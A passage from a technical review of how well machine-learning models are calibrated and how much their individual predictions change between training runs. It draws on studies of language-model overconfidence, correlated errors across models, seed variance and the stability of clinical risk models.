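Confident errors increased mostly because there were more confident answers, but the error rate among those answers also tripled. Averaging token probabilities somewhat overstates confidence in the whole answer. For example, a three-token answer with an average probability of 0.95 has a total probability of only about 0.86. Answers were about equally long at every stage, so this cannot explain the trend. The paper's tables are inconsistent on some figures, giving 38 confident errors in one place and 63 in another for the same base model, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its exact size.

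Supervised fine-tuning improved calibration in Xie and colleagues' paper and worsened it in the Llama project. This is probably because Xie and colleagues trained on the same kinds of question that they tested, including examples of the model judging its own right and wrong answers, while the Llama project used a broad mix of instructions. Minimising log loss fits the model's probabilities to the training data, and this carries over to factual questions only if the training data resemble them.

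Neither comparison repeats the training with new seeds, so the argument that the overconfidence would recur relies on the training objective and on Huang and colleagues' results. They found overconfidence in all five pairs of models they tested, which came from three developers.

### When the data change

A procedure that is calibrated and stable where it was trained can also become miscalibrated elsewhere while remaining just as stable. Suppose the procedure always produces the original A-model, with its scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model is used in a place where only 10% of cases have feature B, whether or not they have A. The four case-level frequencies are unchanged, but the event now occurs in $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 54\%$ of cases with A and in 14% of cases without it, so both scores are 0.16 too high in every run. The A-model's errors for different types of case originally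 cancelled out only because the types were equally common.

Researchers call such a change between training and use *distribution shift*. The relation between features and outcome can change too, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. Retraining on the old data won't reveal either kind of change unless the resulting models happen to respond to it differently.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) is the broadest test here. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers for eight tasks and tested each on familiar images and on images that differed in a realistic way, such as mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital's database, or tissue samples with different staining. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated on both kinds of images than those that started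 from random weights.

Roschewitz and colleagues also combined random sets of three classifiers into ensembles. The ensembles were better calibrated than their members on both kinds of image, whichever other correction was used. Some miscalibration remained, since ensembles of ordinary classifiers were substantially worse calibrated on shifted images than ensembles whose members had been trained with two penalties on overconfidence. The classifiers came from a pool with several network designs, so we can't infer how much calibration would improve from ensembling a single design retrained with new seeds.

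Some single classifiers had their confidence scores adjusted using unrelated pictures of textures, for which the right answer was "every class equally likely". This improved calibration on shifted images but often worsened it on familiar ones. For ensembles, the same adjustment often worsened calibration on both kinds of image. This may be because the texture pictures lower confidence in general, which helps only an overconfident model.

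### Errors that different models share

Comparing models from different developers exposes shared errors less well than one would expect, because models that differ in much more than the seed still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked a wrong option at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

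Part of this overlap may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and a mistake in the answer key would make correct models look wrong together. But a tempting wrong option is as harmful as any other shared error to a user who treats agreement as evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

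Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured shared error and variance separately. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and measured errors in powers of ten. They wrote the error of each answer as the model's overall bias $\mu$, plus an error that all its answers to that question share, plus a remainder that differs from answer to answer. If $A$ is the variance of the shared error across questions and $B$ the variance of the remainder, the mean of $N$ answers has an expected squared error of

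$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as $N$ grows. In the median model, $A$ made up 90.6% of $A+B$. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by 1.7%; it would have reduced it by 74–79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question. When groups of five copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own, the spread within a group fell by 93%, but the shared error barely changed, so accuracy improved little.

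These are repeated answers from one trained model, so $B$ measures randomness in generating answers, not variation across retraining. The comparison between models is more relevant here. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the tendency all the models shared to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning, so the exact shares may not hold for the strongest current systems.

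One model can be more consistent than another without being more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and its smaller version gave to graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of the sets from GPT-4.1 and 62% of the sets from the smaller model. In these high-agreement sets, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 36% of the time for the smaller model.

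Shared errors are not always so common. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of different models was unanimous and wrong on only 6 of 198 science problems, and only four of these were genuine shared errors. In one of those four, the models all followed the same convention for reporting a chemical quantity. How strongly agreement indicates a correct answer depends on the models and the questions, and we need questions with known answers to measure it.

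### What agreement is evidence of

If many runs with new seeds and new data agree on a case, another run of the same procedure will probably give the same answer. That answer isn't due to chance in one training run, and averaging more runs would change it little. But we can't infer from the agreement whether the probability matches how often the outcome occurs, whether the label is correct, or whether either will hold on new kinds of data.

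We can learn more about error from disagreement than from agreement. Kirsch and Gal found that calibration gets worse as disagreement grows. For a single case, a large variance guarantees a large average squared error, as the previous section showed, but the error can also be large when the variance is small. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds in safety-critical uses, and checking bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge.

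Such a check can require few cases when the shared error is large. If the exaggerating procedure gives 100 new cases a score of 0.95, the event should occur in about 95 of them, give or take two. It will occur in only about 70, which is enough to reject the score. A thousand more training runs would not reveal the error, because they would all return 0.95. The cases have to come from the population in which the model will be used, since outcomes from the old population cannot show what has changed.

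## How much do individual predictions change between training runs?

Two runs of the same learning procedure may give different labels to fewer than 1% of cases or to about a third of them, depending on the task, the training data and what changes between the runs. This figure averages over cases that get the same label every time and cases whose label is close to a coin toss.

### What changes from run to run

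Each source of variation answers a different "what if" question.

| What changes | Question |
|---|---|
| Seed | What if training on the same data had used other random choices? |
| Training cases | What if the records had come from other people? |
| Outcomes | What if chance events had turned out differently for the same people? |
| Data preparation | What if the developers had filled in missing values another way? |
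| Numerical execution | What if the same trained model ran on other hardware? |

A new seed usually changes several things at once, including the starting weights and the order of the data, and it is unclear which matters most. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which the starting weights had the larger effect and another that found the opposite. It also cites experiments in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different final network.

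Training twice with the same seed can produce different models, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order can vary. *LODESTAR* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions from retrieved documents, reports two training runs of one configuration on the same file. The runs differed only in rounding, in the answers sampled during training and in how the work was split between chips, and their average scores differed by 0.0010. Across three runs that grouped and ordered the training questions differently, the standard deviation of the average score was 0.0054. These figures compare average scores, so they don't measure how many individual answers changed.

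The chip and number format used to run a model can also change its decisions without any retraining. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a fixed language model with 4 billion parameters to make 204,204 decisions on tasks such as predicting income and hospital readmission. A decision can flip only if the numerical error is at least as large as the distance between the score and the threshold. Standard 32-bit arithmetic on three kinds of graphics chip changed no decisions compared with a more precise reference. A faster, less precise format flipped 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, about 0.02% in each case. The reported overlap implies that only about 22 decisions flipped on both.

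Heavier rounding had a much larger effect. When Zhang and Chu ran a 24-billion-parameter model using 8-bit numbers, it selected 54% of people in an employment task instead of 45%, so at least 9% of the decisions changed. An organisation could therefore change many people's results by moving a model to cheaper hardware settings, without retraining it.

### Measuring the change

With a threshold of 0.5, the four runs in the invented table from the first section agree on Cases A and C but split evenly on Case B.

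| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | 0.90–0.93 | 0.35–0.64 | 0.09–0.12 |
| Range | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Votes for "yes" and "no" | 4–0 | 2–2 | 0–4 |
| Self-consistency | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The *range* is the highest predicted probability minus the lowest. It can only grow as we add runs, so we can't fairly compare the range over 10 runs in one study with the range over 100 in another.

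For Case B, the self-consistency formula from the first section, $1 - 2B_0B_1/(B(B-1))$, gives $1 - (2 \times 2 \times 2)/(4 \times 3) = 1/3$. This is below 0.5 because each run agrees with one other run and disagrees with two.

The disagreement rate compares two runs, $r$ and $s$, over $n$ cases:

$$D_{rs} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_r(x_i) \ne \hat y_s(x_i)\big],$$

where $\hat y_r(x_i)$ is the label that run $r$ gives to case $i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Runs 1 and 2 disagree on one of the three cases, while Runs 1 and 3 disagree on none. Over all six pairs of runs, the average is 2/9. The average self-consistency of the three cases is 7/9, and the two averages always add up to 1.

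An average disagreement rate of 10% can therefore arise in different ways. Every case might have a 10% chance of getting different labels from two runs, or 20% of cases might have a 50% chance while the rest always get the same label. Telling these apart requires measuring the self-consistency of individual cases.

The accuracy of two runs only loosely limits how often they disagree. If each run is wrong on a fraction $e$ of cases, they can disagree on at most a fraction $2e$, because they must agree wherever both are right. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) illustrates this limit with two models that are both 60% accurate but give the same answer in only 20% of cases.

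Some measures of variability compare overall distributions of outputs rather than predictions on individual cases. Banerjee and colleagues compare the distribution of one run's outputs over a whole test set with the average distribution over many runs, and measure what fraction of the outputs they would have to discount for the two to match. This can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy, but it would miss the instability in the two-feature example. The A-model and the B-model each give a score of 0.7 to half the cases and 0.3 to the other half, so their distributions are identical even though they disagree on half the cases.

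### One procedure or all good models

Many studies of conflicting predictions examine a *Rashomon set* instead of repeated runs. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026), in *Data as a Lever*, define it as all models of a given kind whose loss on the training data is at most a chosen limit $\epsilon$:

$$\Theta_\epsilon = \{\theta : L(\theta, D_{\text{train}}) \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters and $L$ for its loss. A common measure of conflict within the set is *ambiguity*, the share of test cases that at least two of its models label differently. A single model that disagrees with the rest makes a case ambiguous, even if training is very unlikely to produce that model.

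In the two-feature example, the A-model and the B-model are equally good, so both belong to the Rashomon set of the best one-question trees. The ambiguity is 50%, while the expected disagreement rate between two independent runs is 25%. If the developers made the procedure always choose the A-model, the disagreement rate would fall to zero but the ambiguity would still be 50%.

Ambiguity also depends on the limit $\epsilon$. Earlier studies found more conflict on noisier tasks, where the classes overlap more. Ganesh and colleagues show that this relationship can reverse when we compare two versions of the same dataset using the same limit. More overlap raises the models' losses, so fewer models fall within the limit and there are fewer conflicts. In one income-prediction example, their measure of conflict was 14% or 24%, depending on how missing values were filled in. Measuring run-to-run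 spread doesn't require this limit, but we have to specify the training procedure and what we vary between runs.

A procedure can also produce models outside the Rashomon set, for example after an unlucky draw of training data. George and colleagues argue that these models still count because the same procedure produced them. When someone is refused a loan, the Rashomon set shows whether some equally good model would have approved it, while repeated runs show how likely the lender was to get such a model.

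### Training on other records

Cooper and colleagues measured how often predicted labels change when the training records change. Their main examples used random forests, which combine many decision trees. They split each dataset into training and test records, drew 101 random resamples of the training records and fitted a model to each. They then compared the models' labels for the same test records, and repeated the process for ten splits.

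On COMPAS, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models gave a different prediction from the majority. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, like Individual 2 in the first section. On Old Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income, most cases were above 0.9, which means that at most five models differed from the majority. The results hardly changed between the ten splits, so the difference between the datasets isn't due to one unusual split.

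Each resample has as many records as the original training set, but some appear more than once, so it contains only about 63% of the distinct records. Models fitted to new full-size samples might vary somewhat less. The repetition seems unlikely to explain the near-even votes on COMPAS, since the same method gave stable labels for most of Old Adult.

Cooper and colleagues also asked whether predictions are less stable for some groups than for others. For each group, they plotted the share of people at or below each level of self-consistency, then measured the area between the two curves, called the *Wasserstein-1 distance*. If one group is less stable at every level, this distance equals the difference between the groups' average self-consistency. In Old Adult, the distance between men and women was 0.127, with less stable predictions for men. Predictions on COMPAS were more arbitrary overall,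 but about equally so for both racial groups, with a distance of only 0.007.

Instability also makes it harder to measure fairness from a single model. Researchers often compare groups by their *false-positive rates*, the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. Logistic regressions on COMPAS had average false-positive rates of 14.7% for non-white people and 12.6% for white people. The gap of 2.1 percentage points had a standard deviation of 1.8, so individual models could show very different gaps. Cooper and colleagues conclude that testing only a few models can make a chance difference look like unfairness. Large gaps in average error rates were rare across the tasks they studied, though Old Adult was one of the exceptions. They propose withholding predictions when the runs disagree too much.

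### Changing only the last layer's starting weights

Even a small random change can affect medical predictions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports on 50 image classifiers for each of 20 combinations of dataset and network design. Within each combination, the classifiers started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data, settings and type of chip. They differed only in the random starting weights of a new final layer.

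The researchers then tested whether each model was significantly less accurate than the best in its group of 50. Only two of the 1,000 models were, partly because the test sets were small. On breast ultrasound images, accuracy varied by up to 16 percentage points within one design, but the 156 test images were too few to establish which models were really better. Models that did well on the validation images, which developers use to choose between models, often did worse on the test images, so picking the model with the best validation score did not reliably identify the best one.

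The rates below are calculated from the reported agreement between pairs of models. Each range covers the four network designs.

| Images | Training images | Disagreement rate of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 11,959 | 0.4–0.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 223,414 | 2.7–4.0% |
| Abdominal CT scans | 34,561 | 3.7–6.7% |
| Retinal (OCT) scans | 97,477 | 4.1–6.1% |
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 7.1–10.6% |

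The dataset with the fewest training images had the highest disagreement between runs, but training set size doesn't explain how the other datasets ranked. The blood cell dataset had the second-fewest images but the most stable predictions, probably because the cells were easy to classify, with accuracy near 99%.

The researchers' headline figures are higher because they count an image as unstable if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the others. By this standard, 1.2% of blood-cell images were unstable with the most stable design, and 50% of breast ultrasound images were unstable with another design. Two randomly chosen models of that second design disagreed on 10.6% of images, which is the more relevant figure for a patient who wants to know how likely another training run would be to change the diagnosis.

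Which patients get unstable predictions can also depend on the network. On chest X-rays, a larger network was no more accurate than a smaller one, and its share of stable predictions was only 0.1 percentage points higher. Yet 5.2% of predictions changed from stable to unstable or the reverse.

The study did not measure calibration, so it isn't direct evidence that calibrated models can be unstable. It cites earlier work for the claim that networks trained this way are well calibrated when combined.

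### Redrawing the outcomes

George and colleagues define *regret* as the variance of a person's predicted probability across models trained on the same people with redrawn outcomes. It measures how much the prediction depends on chance in the recorded outcomes.

For a simple case of logistic regression, in which a separate group of $n$ people have identical features and a probability $p$ of the event, the regret is approximately

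$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and 100 people, the variance is 0.0025, so the standard deviation is 0.05. With 10,000 people, the standard deviation falls to 0.005. Predictions are therefore least stable for people in small groups whose outcomes are hard to predict.

Real data contain only one outcome for each loan, so George and colleagues simulate new ones. They fit a model, use its probabilities to draw a new outcome for each person, and fit a new model to those outcomes. They repeat this many times and calculate the variance of each person's predictions.

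A test of the method used 13 million home loans from Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, and a model built from many decision trees to predict late payments. For 98% of the loans, the regret was below 0.0001, so the predicted probability had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The other 2% is well over 100,000 loans. The highest regret was 0.022, which means a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Borrowers who had fallen behind, whom the lender most needs to identify, were more likely to have high regret and therefore unstable predictions.

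These estimates rely on the first model's probabilities being right, so poor calibration can make a procedure look more stable than it is. George and colleagues note that a model that predicts only 0 or 1 would appear to have no regret, since the redrawn outcomes would never change. Milder overconfidence has a similar effect. If a model predicts 0.95 for cases with a true frequency of 0.7, the variance of each redrawn outcome is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ instead of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$.

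The researchers tested the method on three datasets whose outcomes they had generated themselves, so they knew the true probabilities. The estimates generally followed the true regret, but they varied a lot for some people, and in one dataset they were usually too low for the people with the highest regret. The experiments did not check calibration, so the loan results show that the models were mostly stable but not whether they were calibrated.

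### Language models trained from scratch

Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so most evidence on repeated pretraining comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten training runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size used different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and how the training text was ordered and divided into batches.

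Average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unusual runs of the largest model. Individual answers to multiple-choice questions varied much more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If a model's answers are spread evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. They would differ on more than a third.

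Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of these seeds to compare the models' probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word. They measured the difference between two runs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_s p_r(s)\log\frac{p_r(s)}{p_{r'}(s)},$$

which is zero when runs $r$ and $r'$ give every possible token $s$ the same probability. The runs first became more alike, as they learned how common each token is and largely ignored the context. Between about step 256 and step 2,000 they moved apart again as they began to use the context. After that, the larger models slowly came back together, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

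The average fit to the text improved throughout, even as the runs' predictions diverged. This resembles the limit on calibrated models from the second section, under which runs can disagree most when each has learned some but not all of the differences between cases.

Predictions for common words and grammatical words such as "the" became fairly stable across runs, while predictions for nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more. For rare words, the runs differed more at the end of training than at the start.

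### Fine-tuned language models

*Fine-tuning*, which continues the training of an existing model on a particular task, is cheaper to repeat. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks and compared all ten pairs of runs. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Average accuracy | Two runs agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (SST-2) | 95.7% | 98.1% |
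| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 85.1% | 94.8% |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Choosing a likely cause or effect (COPA) | 73.2% | 67.6% |

On BoolQ, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points between runs, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of questions. On COPA, the standard deviation was 12.8 points, so much of the disagreement probably came from some runs learning the task far better than others.

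Newer and larger models can also change their answers when retrained. Hoque and Hossain (2026, *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to choose which of three statements correctly describes an image. Two runs with different seeds both got 39 of 1,000 items wrong but disagreed on 17 items. Pairs of runs that differed only in the seed disagreed on 16 to 32 items.

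Over twelve runs, 92.0% of the items were always right, 1.8% were always wrong and 6.2% changed between right and wrong. Hoque and Hossain attribute these changes to the seed alone, but the runs also used training sets of three different sizes, so the 6.2% isn't purely an effect of the seed. Still, training set size seems to have mattered little. With the original seed, errors fell from 49 to 35 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 items, but with three new seeds, the average was about 40 at both sizes.

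Retraining can also change most of a model's answers to one type of question. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 for three training seeds of a 36-billion-parameter model that learned to reason in Greek. On logic problems where the correct answer was "true", changing the seed of one configuration reduced the share of correct answers from 84.7% to 17.3%, mostly because the model answered "unknown" instead. The answers to at least 67% of those problems must have changed. The reasoning language was more stable, as all three runs used Greek almost all the time.

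Three runs are too few to tell how often such a collapse occurs. The researchers calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to reliably detect their largest effect, a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a difference of 3.2 points, but they lacked the resources to run either number.

Repeated fine-tuning also leaves out the variation that comes from pretraining, because every run starts from the same pretrained model. The largest repeated pretraining that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten runs of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the resulting models are not public. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models agree more, but their models had at most 410 million parameters, so the finding is weak evidence about how much the answers of today's largest models would change if developers retrained them.

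## Does instability spoil calibration, and does recalibration cure instability?

Instability often spoils calibration, because random errors tend to make a model's predictions too extreme. *Recalibration*, which adjusts a model's scores to match observed frequencies, can correct this, but it may leave most of the variation between runs in place.

### How noise makes predictions too extreme

Suppose each training run predicts the case-level frequency plus a random error:

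$$f_r(x) = \eta(x) + \varepsilon_r(x).$$

The errors average zero, vary across cases and runs, and are independent of η. The average prediction over many runs is then exactly right for every case, but no single run is calibrated. A case can get a high score because its true frequency is high or because its error is positive. The cases with the highest scores therefore include many with positive errors, and the event occurs less often among them than predicted. Among the cases with the lowest scores, it occurs more often than predicted.

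The *calibration slope* measures this effect. It is the slope of the best-fitting straight line that relates outcomes to predictions. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. Since the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the covariance between outcome and prediction is just the variance of η, so

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y, f)}{\text{Var}(f)} = \frac{\text{Var}(\eta)}{\text{Var}(\eta) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

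If η has a variance of 0.04 and the noise a variance of 0.01, the slope is $0.04/0.05 = 0.8$. With an overall event rate of 0.5, the event occurs in about $0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 74\%$ of cases with a score of 0.8 and in about 26% of cases with a score of 0.2.

This is a linear approximation. Frequencies would follow the straight line exactly if η and the errors were normally distributed, but probabilities cannot be normally distributed because they must lie between 0 and 1. Medical researchers usually estimate the slope on the log-odds scale, where its value differs somewhat.

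Much of the noise comes from fitting a complicated model to too few cases. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that such a model captures chance patterns in its training data and then gives risks that are too extreme for new patients, which results in a calibration slope below 1. But a low slope can have other causes. One of their examples is a model of coronary artery disease with a slope of 0.63 at a hospital in Innsbruck. Its developers had trained it on 5,677 patients from 18 other centres, so differences between hospitals may explain more of the low slope than a shortage of data does.

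The damage depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences between people's true risks. When Barreñada and colleagues trained their ovarian cancer models on 400 patients, the average 95% range of 0.22 corresponded to a noise variance of roughly 0.003. If the true risks had a variance of 0.10, which is plausible for a model that separates patients well, the slope would be about 0.97. A departure this small from 1 is hard to detect, which may help explain why the calibration index didn't improve with more data. If the true risks had a variance of only about 0.006, the same noise would lower the slope to about 0.67.

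The noise formula doesn't apply to the A-model and the B-model from the two-feature example, which are unstable but perfectly calibrated. Independent noise makes predictions vary more than η, but the A-model's scores vary less, with a variance of 0.04 compared with 0.08, because the model ignores a useful feature. So instability tends to harm calibration when it comes from noisy estimates, but not necessarily when it comes from a choice between equally good features.

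### What recalibration removes

In the noise example, recalibration moves every score a fifth of the way towards the overall event rate $m$:

$$g_r(x) = m + 0.8\,\big(f_r(x) - m\big).$$

This makes each run calibrated, within the linear approximation, but reduces the run-to-run standard deviation only from 0.10 to 0.08. It also introduces an error that all runs share. With $m = 0.5$, a case with a true frequency of 0.9 now gets 0.82 on average. Over all cases, the expected squared distance from η falls from 0.010 to 0.008, of which 0.0064 is run-to-run variance. The disagreement between the recalibrated runs equals the upper limit for calibrated runs with their grouping loss.

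Recalibration may not change the labels. If the event rate and the threshold are both 0.5, moving a score closer to 0.5 never takes it across the threshold, so every run gives the same labels as before. With a threshold of 0.6, a recalibrated score reaches the threshold only if the original was at least 0.625. If the noise is normal, a case with a true frequency of 0.55 then has a more stable label, because it gets a "yes" in 23% of runs instead of 31%. But a case with a true frequency of 0.65 gets a "no" in 40% of runs instead of 31%, so its label is less stable.

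Recalibration works much better against errors that affect a whole run in the same way. If one run predicts 0.1 too much for everyone and another 0.1 too little, recalibrating each makes them agree completely. But recalibration can also increase the spread between runs. When scores are too moderate, with a slope above 1, it stretches them and enlarges any differences.

### Heart-attack models from large and small samples

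Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, show how both properties depend on the amount of data. They fitted a logistic regression with eight predictors, such as age and blood pressure, to the records of 40,830 heart attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They then drew 500 *bootstrap* samples (random resamples like those Cooper and colleagues used), fitted a new model to each and compared the models' predictions for the original patients. They repeated this with a random subset of 500 patients, 35 of whom died.

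| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for a patient whose original predicted risk was 0.2 | about 0.15–0.25 | about 0–0.8 |
| Average prediction error, mean over patients | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| Average prediction error, highest for any patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| c-statistic of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The *average prediction error* of patient $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \lvert \hat p_{bi} - \hat p_i \rvert,$$

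where $\hat p_i$ is the original model's prediction and $\hat p_{bi}$ the prediction of bootstrap model $b$. Despite its name, it measures the distance from the original model and not from the truth, so it can't detect an error that all the models share. With 500 patients, the mean of 0.023 is about a third of the overall death rate of 7%. The highest value, 0.14, also puts the range of 0 to 0.8 in perspective, since most of the bootstrap models must have been much closer to the original prediction than the ends of that range.

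The *c-statistic* measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Among all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The c-statistic was slightly higher in the small sample than in the large one, and 95% of the bootstrap models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Someone who looked only at the c-statistic would not suspect that predictions for some patients varied so widely.

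The c-statistic is insensitive because it averages over many pairs. With 35 deaths and 465 survivors, there are 16,275 pairs, and each survivor appears in only 35 of them. If one survivor's predicted risk rose from 0 to 0.8, the c-statistic would change by at most 0.002. When many predictions change at once, some pairs move into the right order while others move out of it.

The c-statistic also depends only on how the predictions are ranked, so it can't show whether every prediction is too high. Van Calster and colleagues describe two British models of cardiovascular risk with c-statistics of 0.771 and 0.776. At a 20% risk threshold, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

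Riley and colleagues also calculated a *classification instability index*, the share of bootstrap models that place a patient on the other side of a threshold from the original model. With a threshold of 0.1 and the full data, the index was small except for patients whose predicted risk was very close to 0.1. With 500 patients, the index reached about 15–20% even for some people for whom the original model predicted a risk of 0.2.

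Instability affected calibration in this experiment. The researchers drew a calibration curve for each bootstrap model, showing how often patients died at each level of predicted risk. The curves almost coincided for the full data but spread widely for the small sample. A developer who fits one model and checks it on the same 500 patients would not see this spread. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) warn that a model can look well calibrated on its own training data but be poorly calibrated in the population.

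The bootstrap is practical for developers because it needs no new patients, but it can understate the instability if the original sample is small or unrepresentative. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers report the uncertainty of individual predictions as well as calibration. Its example is CRASH, an online tool for patients with head injuries, which estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability for one hypothetical patient, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. A similar tool, IMPACT, gives a risk without an interval.

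### From the population to the individual

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability, from the population average down to the individual. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues set out four levels of calibration in a similar order in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*. The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

| What one compares | Stability: different runs give | Calibration: one run's predictions match |
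|---|---|---|
| Population average | the same average risk (level 1) | the overall event rate (*mean* calibration) |
| Whole range of scores | the same distribution of risks (level 2) | a straight line with slope 1 and intercept 0 (*weak*), or the event frequency at every score (*moderate*) |
| Subgroups | the same risks within each subgroup (level 3) | no separate level |
| Individuals | the same risk for each person (level 4) | the frequency for every combination of features (*strong*) |

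The calibration defined in the first section is moderate calibration. Each stricter level of calibration implies the looser ones, as *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* points out. Strong calibration means that the model predicts η itself, which Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues consider attainable "only in utopia".

Riley and Collins illustrate the levels of stability with an invented population in which half the people have the event. The true risk depends on a single predictor, and ten further predictors are pure noise. They drew 1,000 samples of a given size, fitted a model to each and applied all the models to the same 100,000 new people. With samples of 100:

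- **Population:** 95% of the models gave an average risk between about 0.42 and 0.58.
- **Subgroup:** among people with low values of the real predictor, the average predicted risk was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.
- **Individual:** one person with a true risk of about 0.5 got predictions from 0.14 to 0.85.

As the sample grew, average risks and calibration curves stabilised before individual predictions did. A study needs about $1.96^2 \times 0.25/0.05^2 \approx 385$ people to estimate an overall risk of 0.5 to within 0.05. At this size, the calibration curves were fairly stable, but individual predictions still varied widely. With 5,000 people, 95% of the average risks were between 0.49 and 0.51, but predictions for a person with a true risk of 0.5 still varied by about 0.1 in either direction.

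Calibration guarantees stability only for the groups in which it holds. If every run's average prediction for a group equals the group's event rate, all the runs agree on that average. Mean calibration in every run therefore guarantees a stable overall average (level 1), and strong calibration guarantees stable individual predictions (level 4), because every run would predict η. Moderate calibration doesn't guarantee stability for individuals, because it holds among those who receive the same prediction, and these groups can change from run to run.

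The A-model and the B-model are an extreme case. They are moderately calibrated and have the same distribution of scores, so they are stable at levels 1 and 2. Among people with feature A, the A-model predicts 0.7 on average and the B-model 0.5. Someone who compared the models within this subgroup would find the instability, but they would miss it if they only checked subgroups unrelated to either feature.

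Two models that predict children's mental health show a milder form of this in real data. Butler, Spirtos and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting 5-year-olds mental health at birth*, used records of 9,768 French children and obtained a calibration slope of 1.04. For a child with a predicted risk of 0.3, the middle 95% of bootstrap predictions ran from 0.22 to 0.41. Butler, Spirtos and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, found a slope of 1.02 in 6,021 British children, or 0.93 after correcting for overfitting. For a child with a predicted risk of 0.2, the same range was 0.10 to 0.30.

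The researchers describe both models as stable, partly because these ranges lie entirely above their threshold of 0.08 for high risk. This fairly describes the labels, but the highest plausible risk for the British child is three times the lowest. The British model's average prediction error was only 0.008, mainly because most children had low predicted risks, with a median of 0.04. Only eight children had a predicted risk of at least 0.25, too few to check whether the highest predictions were calibrated.

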